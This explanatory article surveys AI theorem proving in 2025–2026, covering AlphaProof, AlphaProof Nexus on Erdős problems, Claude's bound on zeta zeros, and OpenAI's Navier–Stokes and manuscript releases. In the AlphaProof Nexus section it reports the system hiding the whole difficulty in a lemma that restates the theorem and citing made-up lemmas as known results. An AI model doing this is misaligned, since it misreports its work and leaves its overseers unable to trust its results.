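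For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training while it works, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. It generates millions of variants of a single problem and learns from them until it can solve the original. One variant of the small goal above might be that n(n + 1)(n + 2) is a multiple of 3. This table gives the share of past Olympiad problems that AlphaProof proved with different amounts of computing. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

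| Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days, training on variants | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days, training on variants | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The results in the last row took a thousand times as much computing as those in the second. The extra computing helped a lot in algebra, but AlphaProof still failed on about four in five combinatorics problems.

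AlphaProof's proofs can be surprisingly short. In a problem from the 2020 Olympiad, the numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 add up to 1, and the task is to show that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is less than 1. AlphaProof proved this in two steps. It first used a standard inequality about averages to show that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². It then called a tactic for polynomial inequalities, with hints about the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a.

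The longer proofs are much harder to read, partly because AlphaProof often names a variable `and`. They can also stop working when Lean changes. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a forum thread opened by Eric Wieser of DeepMind, Timothy Chow reported an error after copying one of the proofs into a newer version of Lean, and another user explained that a tactic used in the proof had changed.

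### The 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that people first translated the six Olympiad problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof then solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

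Two former Olympiad gold medalists, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, graded the solutions. All four earned the full seven points, for a total of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The comparison with students is loose because students had two sessions of four and a half hours each, while DeepMind's systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days for the others.

Four of the six problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For example, one asked for all pairs of numbers with a certain property, and AlphaProof needed to be given the pair (1, 1) before it could prove that this was the only one. According to a passage from the *Nature* paper quoted in Wieser's thread, Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers using Python. The correct answer was among them each time, even for a combinatorics problem whose answer AlphaProof then failed to prove.

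### What models do now

That result is now out of date. Two other systems reached the gold-medal level in 2025, and AI systems now routinely solve more than 99 percent of a standard set of high-school problems in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) compares newer systems on 100 Lean statements, half of them research results that already have human proofs.

| System | Statements proved |
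| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, single answer without Lean | 38.6% |
| AlphaProof, without training on variants | 48.7% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna, using Lean | 62% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, development version | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5, using Lean | 68% |

The comparison leaves out newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, but it already shows a general model with access to Lean doing better than a system trained specifically to prove theorems in Lean. General models can also find proofs in ordinary prose.

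### AlphaProof Nexus

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system in which Gemini 3.1 Pro plans the proof and AlphaProof fills in gaps.

A person supplies a Lean file with the theorem and `sorry` in place of a proof. Gemini writes a sketch that splits the theorem into smaller claims, most of them also ending in `sorry`. Lean reports any errors, and AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each claim. On one Erdős problem, AlphaProof proved three claims but failed on a fourth. Gemini classed the fourth as too big and broke it into smaller lemmas, which AlphaProof proved.

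Ten copies of this process share their sketches. A cheaper Gemini model helps decide which sketch to continue by ranking seven at a time on how clear, plausible and original they look. These rankings are converted into ratings like those used in chess, giving the search a graded score that a proof checker can't provide. Lean still checks the final version.

The system's proof sketches are often bad. When Tsoukalas and colleagues studied failed attempts, they found that the system often left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the theorem. Telling it not to do this didn't help. It also relied on made-up lemmas that it described as known results.

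### Nine Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains an online catalog of more than 1,200 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Volunteers had stated 353 of the unsolved problems in Lean by early February 2026. AlphaProof Nexus tried all 353 and solved nine.

One of the nine concerns van der Waerden numbers. If we color each whole number from 1 to N red or blue and N is large enough, some k equally spaced numbers always share a color. W(k) is the smallest such N. For example, W(3) is 9. The question was whether the gap between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit. AlphaProof Nexus proved that it does by showing that the gap is always at least k.

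The proof starts with a coloring of the numbers below W(k) in which no k equally spaced numbers share a color. We add k more numbers one at a time. We color each one red unless that would complete a red run of k + 1 equally spaced numbers, in which case we color it blue. This fails only if some new number x would complete both a red run and a blue run.

Let r be the spacing of the red run and b the spacing of the blue run. The number just before x in each run must also be new, since otherwise the old coloring would contain k equally spaced numbers of one color. The k new numbers are consecutive, so r and b are both less than k. Going back b steps from x along the red run leads to x − rb, and so does going back r steps along the blue run. That number can't be both red and blue, so each new number can always be given at least one of the two colors without completing a run of k + 1. Therefore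 W(k + 1) is at least W(k) + k.

The question dates from 1981, but the proof needs no advanced mathematics. The proof settles only a variant of the main problem in Bloom's catalog. The nine results are Lean statements that belong to seven numbered problems. Two of the results answer questions that had been open for 56 years, since 1970, but the second answer implies the first.

The second test used unproved conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalog of number sequences. AlphaProof Nexus tried 492 of these conjectures and proved 44.

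### What the proofs cost

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars for each Erdős problem solved. That figure excludes the 344 failures, each of which could run for up to 3,000 sessions, and they acknowledge that finding the solvable problems was a significant expense.

They then reran the nine problems with a basic version that used only Gemini and Lean, without AlphaProof, ratings or shared sketches. It also solved all nine. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems, but about twice as expensive on the rest. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic version with smaller Gemini models solved any. The progress since 2024 therefore seems to come mainly from better general models. But the full version had already solved these nine, so the test can't show which version would have solved more of the 353.

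AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of 353 Erdős problems, or about 2.5 percent. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* cites Terence Tao's earlier warning that AI succeeded on only one or two percent of Erdős problems, mostly easier ones. DeepMind's first runs on a fixed set of 100 open conjectures, drawn from the same collection as the Erdős statements, solved none. People and AI systems have since settled 14 of them, and three more turned out to have answers in the literature already.

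### Winning on a faulty statement

Some of the system's early successes were too easy. One Erdős problem concerns a set of numbers A for which the sums of two members have positive density, meaning roughly that they make up a positive share of all numbers. The problem is whether A can always be split into two parts whose sums also have positive density. The Lean version used natural density, the limit of the share among the first N numbers as N grows. If the share never settles, the limit doesn't exist, so a split could fail even when neither part is sparse.

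AlphaProof Nexus disproved this version. Bloom pointed out that Erdős probably meant upper density, the highest level that the share keeps approaching, which always exists. After people corrected the statement, the system proved that such a split is always possible. It also settled an unintended version of the problem about sums of numbers written in bases 3 and 4, then solved the corrected version.

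Something similar happened with a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list. The problem asks whether two families of functions are the same. The system solved it for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample. People stated in Lean that it was a counterexample, and AlphaProof Nexus proved the statement.

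DeepMind now runs AlphaProof regularly on the whole collection of conjectures to find such mistakes. Firsching and colleagues write that inspecting the results mainly reveals faulty statements. Contributors have corrected 291 so far. In one, a definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. But Lean also assigns a coefficient of 0 to every power above the polynomial's degree, and 0 is even, so no polynomial met the definition.

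An audit of the 100 statements in the comparison above found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Most of these errors did not make the task easier. Four statements were impossible to prove as written, and seven were still at least as hard as the originals. The other three were weaker than intended, so a quick proof of a famous conjecture is a good reason to reread the statement.

Other researchers can also use well-checked statements. In 2026, people announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when polynomial maps can be reversed, and a solution to the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere. Lean proofs of statements already in the collection confirmed both.

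### What people still decided

The two tests in the May 2026 paper left different amounts of the work to people.

| Task | Erdős problems | Integer sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the problem | Volunteers, through what they had already stated in Lean | Gemini, which picked 500 of 2,649 conjectures; a Lean upgrade ruled out eight |
| Stating it | Volunteers, with later corrections | A Gemini-based system |
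| Choosing the route and inventing the key ideas | AlphaProof Nexus | AlphaProof Nexus |
| Searching and carrying out the steps | AlphaProof Nexus | AlphaProof Nexus |
| Checking | Lean for the proof, experts for the statement | Lean for the proof, people for the statement |
| Explaining | People, partly from AI drafts | People, for a few of the proofs |

For the sequences, people set only the criteria, telling Gemini to choose conjectures that were interesting but not famous. AlphaProof Nexus had to show that each formal definition gave the right first few terms before it could start on the conjecture. People reviewed the proofs afterward and counted only those with a correct statement and no earlier proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues don't report how many they rejected, so it is unclear how well Gemini stated the conjectures.

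Other projects with AlphaProof Nexus relied more on mathematicians. Gergely Bérczi of Aarhus University, the first research mathematician to use it, identified suitable problems, validated its solutions and helped write readable versions of the proofs. In an optimization problem, people left the step sizes of an algorithm unspecified, and the system found new step sizes and a proof that they worked.

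People also judged how much the solutions mattered. After DeepMind shared its answers to the two questions from 1970, readers noticed that a small change to a construction in the original paper would also have answered them. Another of the nine results followed from an argument that three mathematicians had already published.

In one case, both the conjecture and the proof came from programs. Graffiti, which generates conjectures about networks, proposed a bound in 1996, and AlphaProof Nexus proved it 30 years later.

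## A bound on the zeros of the zeta function, August 2026

In August 2026 Claude proved that more than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. Jarred Sumner, the Anthropic employee who ran the sessions, is not a mathematician. He asked Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and most of his messages were encouragement. Anthropic published long records of the work, which make this the best documented case of an AI system finding a significant proof with almost no mathematical direction from a person.

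### The zeta function and the critical line

For a number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For example, ζ(2) is π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler showed that the sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p, which connects the function to the primes. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1.

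A zero is a value of s at which the function equals 0. The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros. All the others have a real part, a, between 0 and 1, and one of them is about 0.5 + 14.13i. The Riemann hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly ½. On a graph of the complex numbers, the points with real part ½ form a vertical line called the critical line. Any nontrivial zero off this line would have a mirror-image zero on the other side, at the same height.

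Short of proving the hypothesis itself, mathematicians tried to show that it holds for a large share of the zeros. They count the zeros up to some height and ask what share must lie on the line as the height grows. Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, gives the history:

| Year | Who | Share on the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1942 | Selberg | More than zero |
| 1974 | Levinson | More than 1/3 |
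| 1989 | Conrey | More than 2/5 |
| 2020 | Pratt, Robles, Zaharescu and Zeindler | More than 5/12, or about 41.7% |
| 2026 | Claude | More than 67.25% |

Anthropic gives the last two figures as 41.6 and 67.2 percent. Even 100 percent would not prove the hypothesis, as Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* explains. There could still be infinitely many exceptions, just as there are infinitely many square numbers even though their share of the whole numbers approaches zero.

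### The idea of the proof

The number two thirds goes back to 1973, when Hugh Montgomery proved, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning that they count once. (The equation (x − 1)² = 0 has a double zero at 1, which counts twice.) He used the primes to evaluate a sum over pairs of zeros, then dropped terms that cannot be negative if the hypothesis is true.

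Aryan, and later Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, showed that the first step doesn't need the Riemann hypothesis. The obstacle was the second step, because zeros off the critical line can produce negative terms. In *Zeta Zeros in a narrow vertical box*, Goldston and Suriajaya (2026) could avoid this problem only by assuming that all the zeros were very close to the line.

Claude got around it with a quadratic form, an expression such as 2xy or x² + 3y² in which every term has degree two. We can write any quadratic form as a combination of squares by rotating the axes. For example, 2xy = u² − v², where u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2. This form has one positive square and one negative square, with coefficients 1 and −1. The rank of a form is its total number of squares, so this one has rank two.

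André Weil had found a quadratic form that can be worked out either from the zeros or from the primes. Claude used a finite version of it for the N zeros between heights T and 2T. Leaving out errors that become negligible as T grows, the zeros contribute as follows:

- A simple zero on the line adds a square with coefficient 1.
- A double zero on the line adds a square with coefficient 2.
- A pair of simple zeros off the line adds a positive square and a negative one. Their coefficients add up to 2, so the positive one is at least 2.

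The primes show that all the coefficients add up to N and that their squares add up to 4N/3.

Suppose that the contributions of different zeros don't overlap, and that s of the N zeros are simple and on the line. These add s to the sum of squared coefficients. A double zero or a pair off the line adds at least 4, or at least 2 per zero. The sum is at most 4N/3, so s + 2(N − s) is at most 4N/3, and s is at least 2N/3.

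Neighboring zeros do overlap, which mixes up their squares. The main new step is an inequality showing that the bound holds anyway. If P has no negative squares and Q has at most b positive ones, then

rank P ≥ 2 tr P + 4 tr Q − 4b − ‖P + Q‖²

where tr is the sum of a form's coefficients and ‖P + Q‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients of P + Q. Let P be the part that comes from the s simple zeros on the line, and Q the rest. The rank of P is at most s. Every positive square in Q uses up at least two zeros, so tr P + 2b is at most N. The right side is therefore at least 4N − 2N − 4N/3, which is 2N/3 again. A better choice of test functions lowers 4/3 to about 1.3275, which raises the bound to 67.25 percent.

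### What Sumner asked for

Sumner first told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. In early August Sumner told it to resume and to "take a big leap of faith in your capabilities". Claude replied that a proof either exists or doesn't, and that "confidence is not an input to that". When he pressed, it began a broad search.

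One instance of Claude acted as coordinator. It wrote instructions for subagents, separate instances that saw only those instructions and the files they were told to read. It launched 60 of them, and the work took about 38 hours. Claude's own account, Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, sorts them by what they turned out to be for:

| Role | Subagents |
| --- | --- |
| Finding the two key steps | 2 |
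| Other work useful to the paper | 6 |
| Attempts on the Riemann hypothesis that failed, were cancelled or went unused | 30 |
| Side results and tools | 7 |
| Checking claims | 13 |
| Searching the literature | 1 |
| Writing the paper | 1 |

According to the company's shorter post, 13 subagents contributed ideas to the two that found the key steps. According to the longer account, seven of those 13 were working on something else.

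Three of the first thirteen approaches grew from Sumner's mathematical suggestions, and all three failed. Anthropic thinks his encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial skepticism. That is plausible, but nobody has reported running the same search without the encouragement.

### How the question changed

Early on, one subagent noticed that a quadratic form related to Weil's had many negative squares. The coordinator did nothing with this for twelve hours. Then Sumner asked for "more ideas and directions", and the coordinator proposed using the negative squares to limit the number of zeros off the critical line. Enrico Bombieri had connected negative squares to such zeros in 2000.

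E2, the subagent given this task, found no negative squares in the finite versions it could compute from the primes, so the plan failed. It then counted positive squares. If the coefficients add up to N and their squares to 4N/3, at least 3N/4 of them must be positive. Each distinct zero on the line accounts for at most one positive square, and so does each pair off the line. With n such zeros and p such pairs, n + p is at least 3N/4 and n + 2p is at most N, so n is at least N/2, which already beat the record.

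Sumner's next important message was "Push it to 2/3". The coordinator had predicted this request three minutes earlier. It gave a new subagent Montgomery's argument but recommended a different way of improving the bound. The subagent found that this didn't work and proved the rank inequality instead. Four minutes after the subagent saved the proof, an infrastructure error stopped it. The coordinator read the file and restarted the subagent.

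In an appendix on the discovery, Alpöge and Furman (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, write that the search turned to the share of zeros on the line only after the first bound had survived review. This makes the change of question sound more accidental than it was. The coordinator had already asked E2, in its instructions, whether the method could reproduce a theorem of that kind. So Claude had included the easier question in its plan, though it did not expect the answer it got.

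| Task | In the zeta result | Who did it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the problem | The Riemann hypothesis; the share of zeros on the line; the target of two thirds | Sumner; Claude; Sumner |
| Stating it | A bound on the share of simple zeros on the line | Claude, using standard definitions |
| Choosing the route | Counting the squares in Weil's form | Claude |
| Inventing the key ideas | Counting positive squares; the rank inequality | Claude, building on earlier human work |
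| Searching and carrying out the steps | About 60 subagents | Claude |
| Checking | The proof, its novelty and a Lean version | Claude, Lean and mathematicians |
| Explaining | The paper, then simpler proofs | Claude, then mathematicians |

Sumner's assignment was broad and set a subject more than a direction. Claude made most of the choices within it, but did not start from nothing. In *Zeta Zeros on the Critical Line*, Goldston and Suriajaya (2025) had isolated the obstacle in Montgomery's argument and asked what would follow if someone removed it. E2 had no internet access and reached the same question another way.

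Claude also told Sumner that it had answered a different question. When he asked whether the paper proved or disproved the Riemann hypothesis, the coordinator answered, "Neither. Flatly, unambiguously." Without that answer, a person who couldn't follow the mathematics might easily have mistaken the paper's result for a proof or disproof of the hypothesis.

Lean can check the theorem but not this history, which comes from Anthropic's records. Claude wrote the longest account without human editing, and the transcript in Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) omits the model's private reasoning. The company's descriptions of Sumner's role also differ in emphasis. Its post describes his input as mostly encouragement, while the paper's acknowledgments call him its human co-author "in every meaningful sense".

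### Checking the result

When E2 reported its bound of one half, the coordinator wrote, "my prior is that it's wrong". It sent the proof to three subagents, which each looked for a different possible flaw and could not see the others' reports. They confirmed the argument but found a gap, and one of them showed how to repair it. Another subagent re-proved the calculation with primes without seeing E2's version.

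One checker proved the rank inequality independently in under two minutes and tested it on 100,000 random cases. Another was at least 99 percent sure of the inequality but put the chance that the full two-thirds theorem was right at about 40 percent, because the theorem depended heavily on the calculation with primes.

The subagents downloaded 54 papers to check that the result was new. They found no earlier proof, but they credited Baluyot and colleagues with a key ingredient that Aryan had proved first. Anthropic corrected the attribution on August 13.

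The coordinator decided that more checking by copies of itself would add nothing, and wrote, "The next reader should be a person." Anthropic mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman checked and shortened the proof, and outside experts Brian Conrey and Daniel Goldston read it. Claude and Eric Easley, also of Anthropic, produced a Lean version that passes `comparator` and uses only the three standard axioms.

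### What mathematicians did with it

James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". Within a month Lamzouri had a simpler proof. He found Claude's argument intricate and its main mechanism hard to see, so he replaced the matrix construction with a single inequality. His proof also gave new results, including that at least 88.76 percent of the zeros are simple, on the critical line, or both.

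In November, Ye (2026) derived the bound from work by Bombieri and by Murty and Zaharescu in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, and asked whether someone could have combined the two 26 years before Claude did. If so, Claude's advantage came partly from trying a combination that specialists had overlooked. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that same month, which Lean accepted, goes further than Claude's bound on the share of zeros on the line by showing that all of them are there.

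### The unit distance conjecture

Two other results from 2026 came with less complete records. On May 20 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, nearly every point has four neighbors at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs. With spacing 1/5, nearly every point has twelve, because a point 3 steps across and 4 up is as far away as a point 5 steps along an axis. That makes about 6n pairs.

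Erdős believed that no arrangement could do much better than the best grids of this kind, in which the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero, and Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The grids come from the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced these with number systems that have more symmetries.

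OpenAI (2026) describes the proof as autonomous and says that it was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, without targeting this one. But Ngo (2026) writes in *OpenAI chatbot solves 80-year-old math problem, drawing praise from experts* that the OpenAI researchers Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke asked the model whether the conjecture was correct. Both accounts can be true, and in both, people chose the problem and the model found the proof. OpenAI published only an abridged version of the model's reasoning. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

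### The Jacobian conjecture

On July 19 Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is about maps that send each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near a point, and where it isn't zero, the map can be reversed nearby. According to the conjecture, which dates from 1939, a map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can be reversed as a whole by another polynomial map. The counterexample sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

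```
(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) confirms that the determinant is always −2. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. The conjecture is still open for two variables.

Anyone can check this example by hand, but it is much harder to learn how Alpöge and Claude found it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) note in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that the announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work that led to the map. Anthropic later added that the prompt included encouragement similar to Sumner's. Some commentators credited Alpöge with guiding the search toward promising polynomials,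 while a commenter in a forum thread started by j2kun complained that Alpöge and Mathew had not shared the conversation.

People explained the Jacobian counterexample within days. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) credits Gallagher with an infinite family of counterexamples on July 20 and Speyer with a geometric explanation on July 23. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) later reached essentially the same map by starting from the polynomial x + x²y and extending it to three variables. An expert could therefore have given Claude a useful hint. Sumner was much less able to give one for the zeta function, which is one reason to believe Anthropic's account of how little he steered the work.

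## Navier-Stokes and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, September and October 2026

Claude's work on the zeta function used about 60 subagents. A month later, about 10,000 OpenAI agents running at once solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems.

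### What the problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density 1, the main one is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force, such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves along, and the right side adds up what pushes on it.

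Nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, or "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity works against this by smoothing out the motion. Real fluids consist of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, so a singularity would mean the equations had failed to describe them.

Solving the official problem requires proving one of four statements. Under A and B, a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth, and under C and D, some smooth flow with a smooth outside force breaks down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D, with a version in Lean. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force produces a vortex that spirals inward and stretches "like spaghetti". The energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. For example, if the speed doubles while the volume falls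 to an eighth, the energy in that region halves.

It's easy to make a fluid blow up on paper if any force is allowed. One can choose a motion that blows up, put it into the equation and call whatever is left over the force. The hard part is keeping the leftover smooth. A much simpler equation, du/dt = u² + f, has the same difficulty. Here are two motions that start at rest:

| Motion | When it becomes infinite | Force left over |
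| --- | --- | --- |
| u = t/(1 − t) | t = 1 | (1 + t)/(1 − t), which also becomes infinite |
| u = tan t | t = π/2 | 1, at all times |

In the first row, an infinite force causes the infinite speed, so the example is worthless. In the second, du/dt and u² both become infinite, but they differ by exactly 1, so a small constant force is enough to make the speed infinite. OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* establishes a similar cancellation in the real equations, in a proof of more than 116 pages.

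### What OpenAI's staff did

OpenAI's staff steered this work much more than Sumner had steered Claude. By OpenAI's account, they heard a rumor on September 1 that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, and they assigned groups of agents to all the open prize problems and a few easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups got statements A and B and others got C and D, so nobody had to guess whether to look for a proof or a disproof.

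One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that their solutions can blow up with no outside force. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding system, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The agents finished 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours on the Lean proof. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

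The staff's most important decision was probably to move to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result. This was a choice of route, but a research manager could make it without knowing how the proof would go. OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results.

### The dispute over credit

The rumor was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had helped check Claude's zeta proof. They had worked together privately for about a year, using Claude, Codex and other models. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, they published a proof that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force, and results on two related equations.

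Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a singularity from infinitely many layers. Tao (2026) explains that each new layer is a small, rapidly varying correction. The slower motion already present amplifies this correction until it dominates, in time for the next layer to be added. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had shown that this works with a rough force. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth pieces can add up to something rough. For example, the waves sin(4ⁿx)/2ⁿ halve in height each time n increases by 1, so their sum is finite, but their slopes reach 2ⁿ, and the sum has no slope at any point.

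Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI's choice of problem was no coincidence. He says that almost nobody else was trying to reach the Clay problem through a smooth force, and that a model given only the problem statement would not find that route in a few days. He also says that OpenAI first told him the human input was very small, and that he learned only during a call on September 6 that a whole team had been involved. OpenAI's published account also describes a team effort, so the two sides now mostly agree on that. It adds that agents received all four statements, which is another possible explanation for the route.

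The more serious question is whether the pair's unpublished drafts, which they had put into Codex, helped OpenAI's model. Buckmaster says he doesn't know and isn't accusing anyone. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly, neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, and nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it can't rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) describes the issue as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

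OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts, but its announcement doesn't include them, so outsiders have less to examine than they do with Anthropic's records of the zeta work. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that accounts of the private conversations also differ. It also covers a declaration by 25 Fields medalists about competition between AI companies.

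OpenAI recognizes the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force and doesn't intend to claim the prize. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. In his view, then, people worked out an important part of the approach years before either group of models started work.

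### Blowup without a force

OpenAI's theorem left statements A and B open because it requires an external force on the fluid. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without one.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that experts had expected that the strategy might work. It starts with a computer-built flow that nearly repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales. If a flow without a force satisfies the equations, so does a copy that is half the size, moves twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time. If the first stage lasts one second and each later stage is such a copy of the one before, the stages last 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds in total, and the speed doubles infinitely many times within that period.

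The computer's flow satisfies the equations only approximately. If the problem allows a force, one could try to count the error as part of it. Otherwise the error must be exactly zero, so the proof has to show that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. Similarly, 1.41² is less than 2 and 1.42² is more, which proves that an exact square root of 2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42.

| Equations | Outside force | Who proved blowup | Published |
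| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euler | Smooth | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with several models | September 7 |
| Euler | None | OpenAI's agents | September 8 |
| Navier–Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI's agents | September 8 |
| Euler | None | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with AI | November |
| Navier–Stokes | None | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI | November |

Lean has accepted at least four of these five proofs, but some of them are very hard to read.

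Alpöge and Buckmaster had checked their September Euler proof in Lean by August 22. Buckmaster called the first version that a model wrote "the most horrendous I have ever read". After two more weeks of rewriting, he still apologized for the published paper as "AI slop". Tao calls the November paper on Navier–Stokes "technically human-readable" but says it needs more work before it is a properly written proof.

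### Four thousand problems

For the October release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI prompted the model only once for most of the problems. The model therefore made progress on about 9 percent of the 4,000 problems, with little or none of the steering that the Navier–Stokes agents received.

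One result extends a question much like the four color problem. The question is how many colors we need to color every point of the plane so that no two points exactly 1 apart have the same color.

Three colors are not enough. Suppose points A, B and C are all 1 apart, so they must have three different colors. Let D be the mirror image of A across the line BC. D is also 1 away from both B and C, so it must have A's color. The distance from A to D is √3, and we can rotate the whole figure around A, so every point at distance √3 from A must have A's color. But two of those points are 1 apart, so they must have different colors, which is a contradiction.

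Seven colors are enough to color the plane so that no two points of the same color are exactly 1 apart. One such coloring uses a grid of regular hexagons, each 0.9 across at its widest, with seven colors repeated in a pattern that keeps hexagons of the same color as far apart as possible. Two points in one hexagon are at most 0.9 apart, and points in different hexagons of the same color are at least 1.19 apart.

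The answer therefore lay between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four colors with a set of 1,581 points and the help of a computer. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a proof that five colors are not enough either, which leaves six and seven. With partial results like this one, the model may also have chosen exactly what to prove, because an open question doesn't determine which partial answer to aim for.

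### Checking 722 manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three was about Weil classes, a test case for the Hodge conjecture.

Kevin Buzzard wrote on his Xena Project blog that about 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives a lower figure, 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22 percent. But the 162 may be a count of problems rather than manuscripts, since it is about 44 percent of the 372 problems, which is close to Buzzard's figure.

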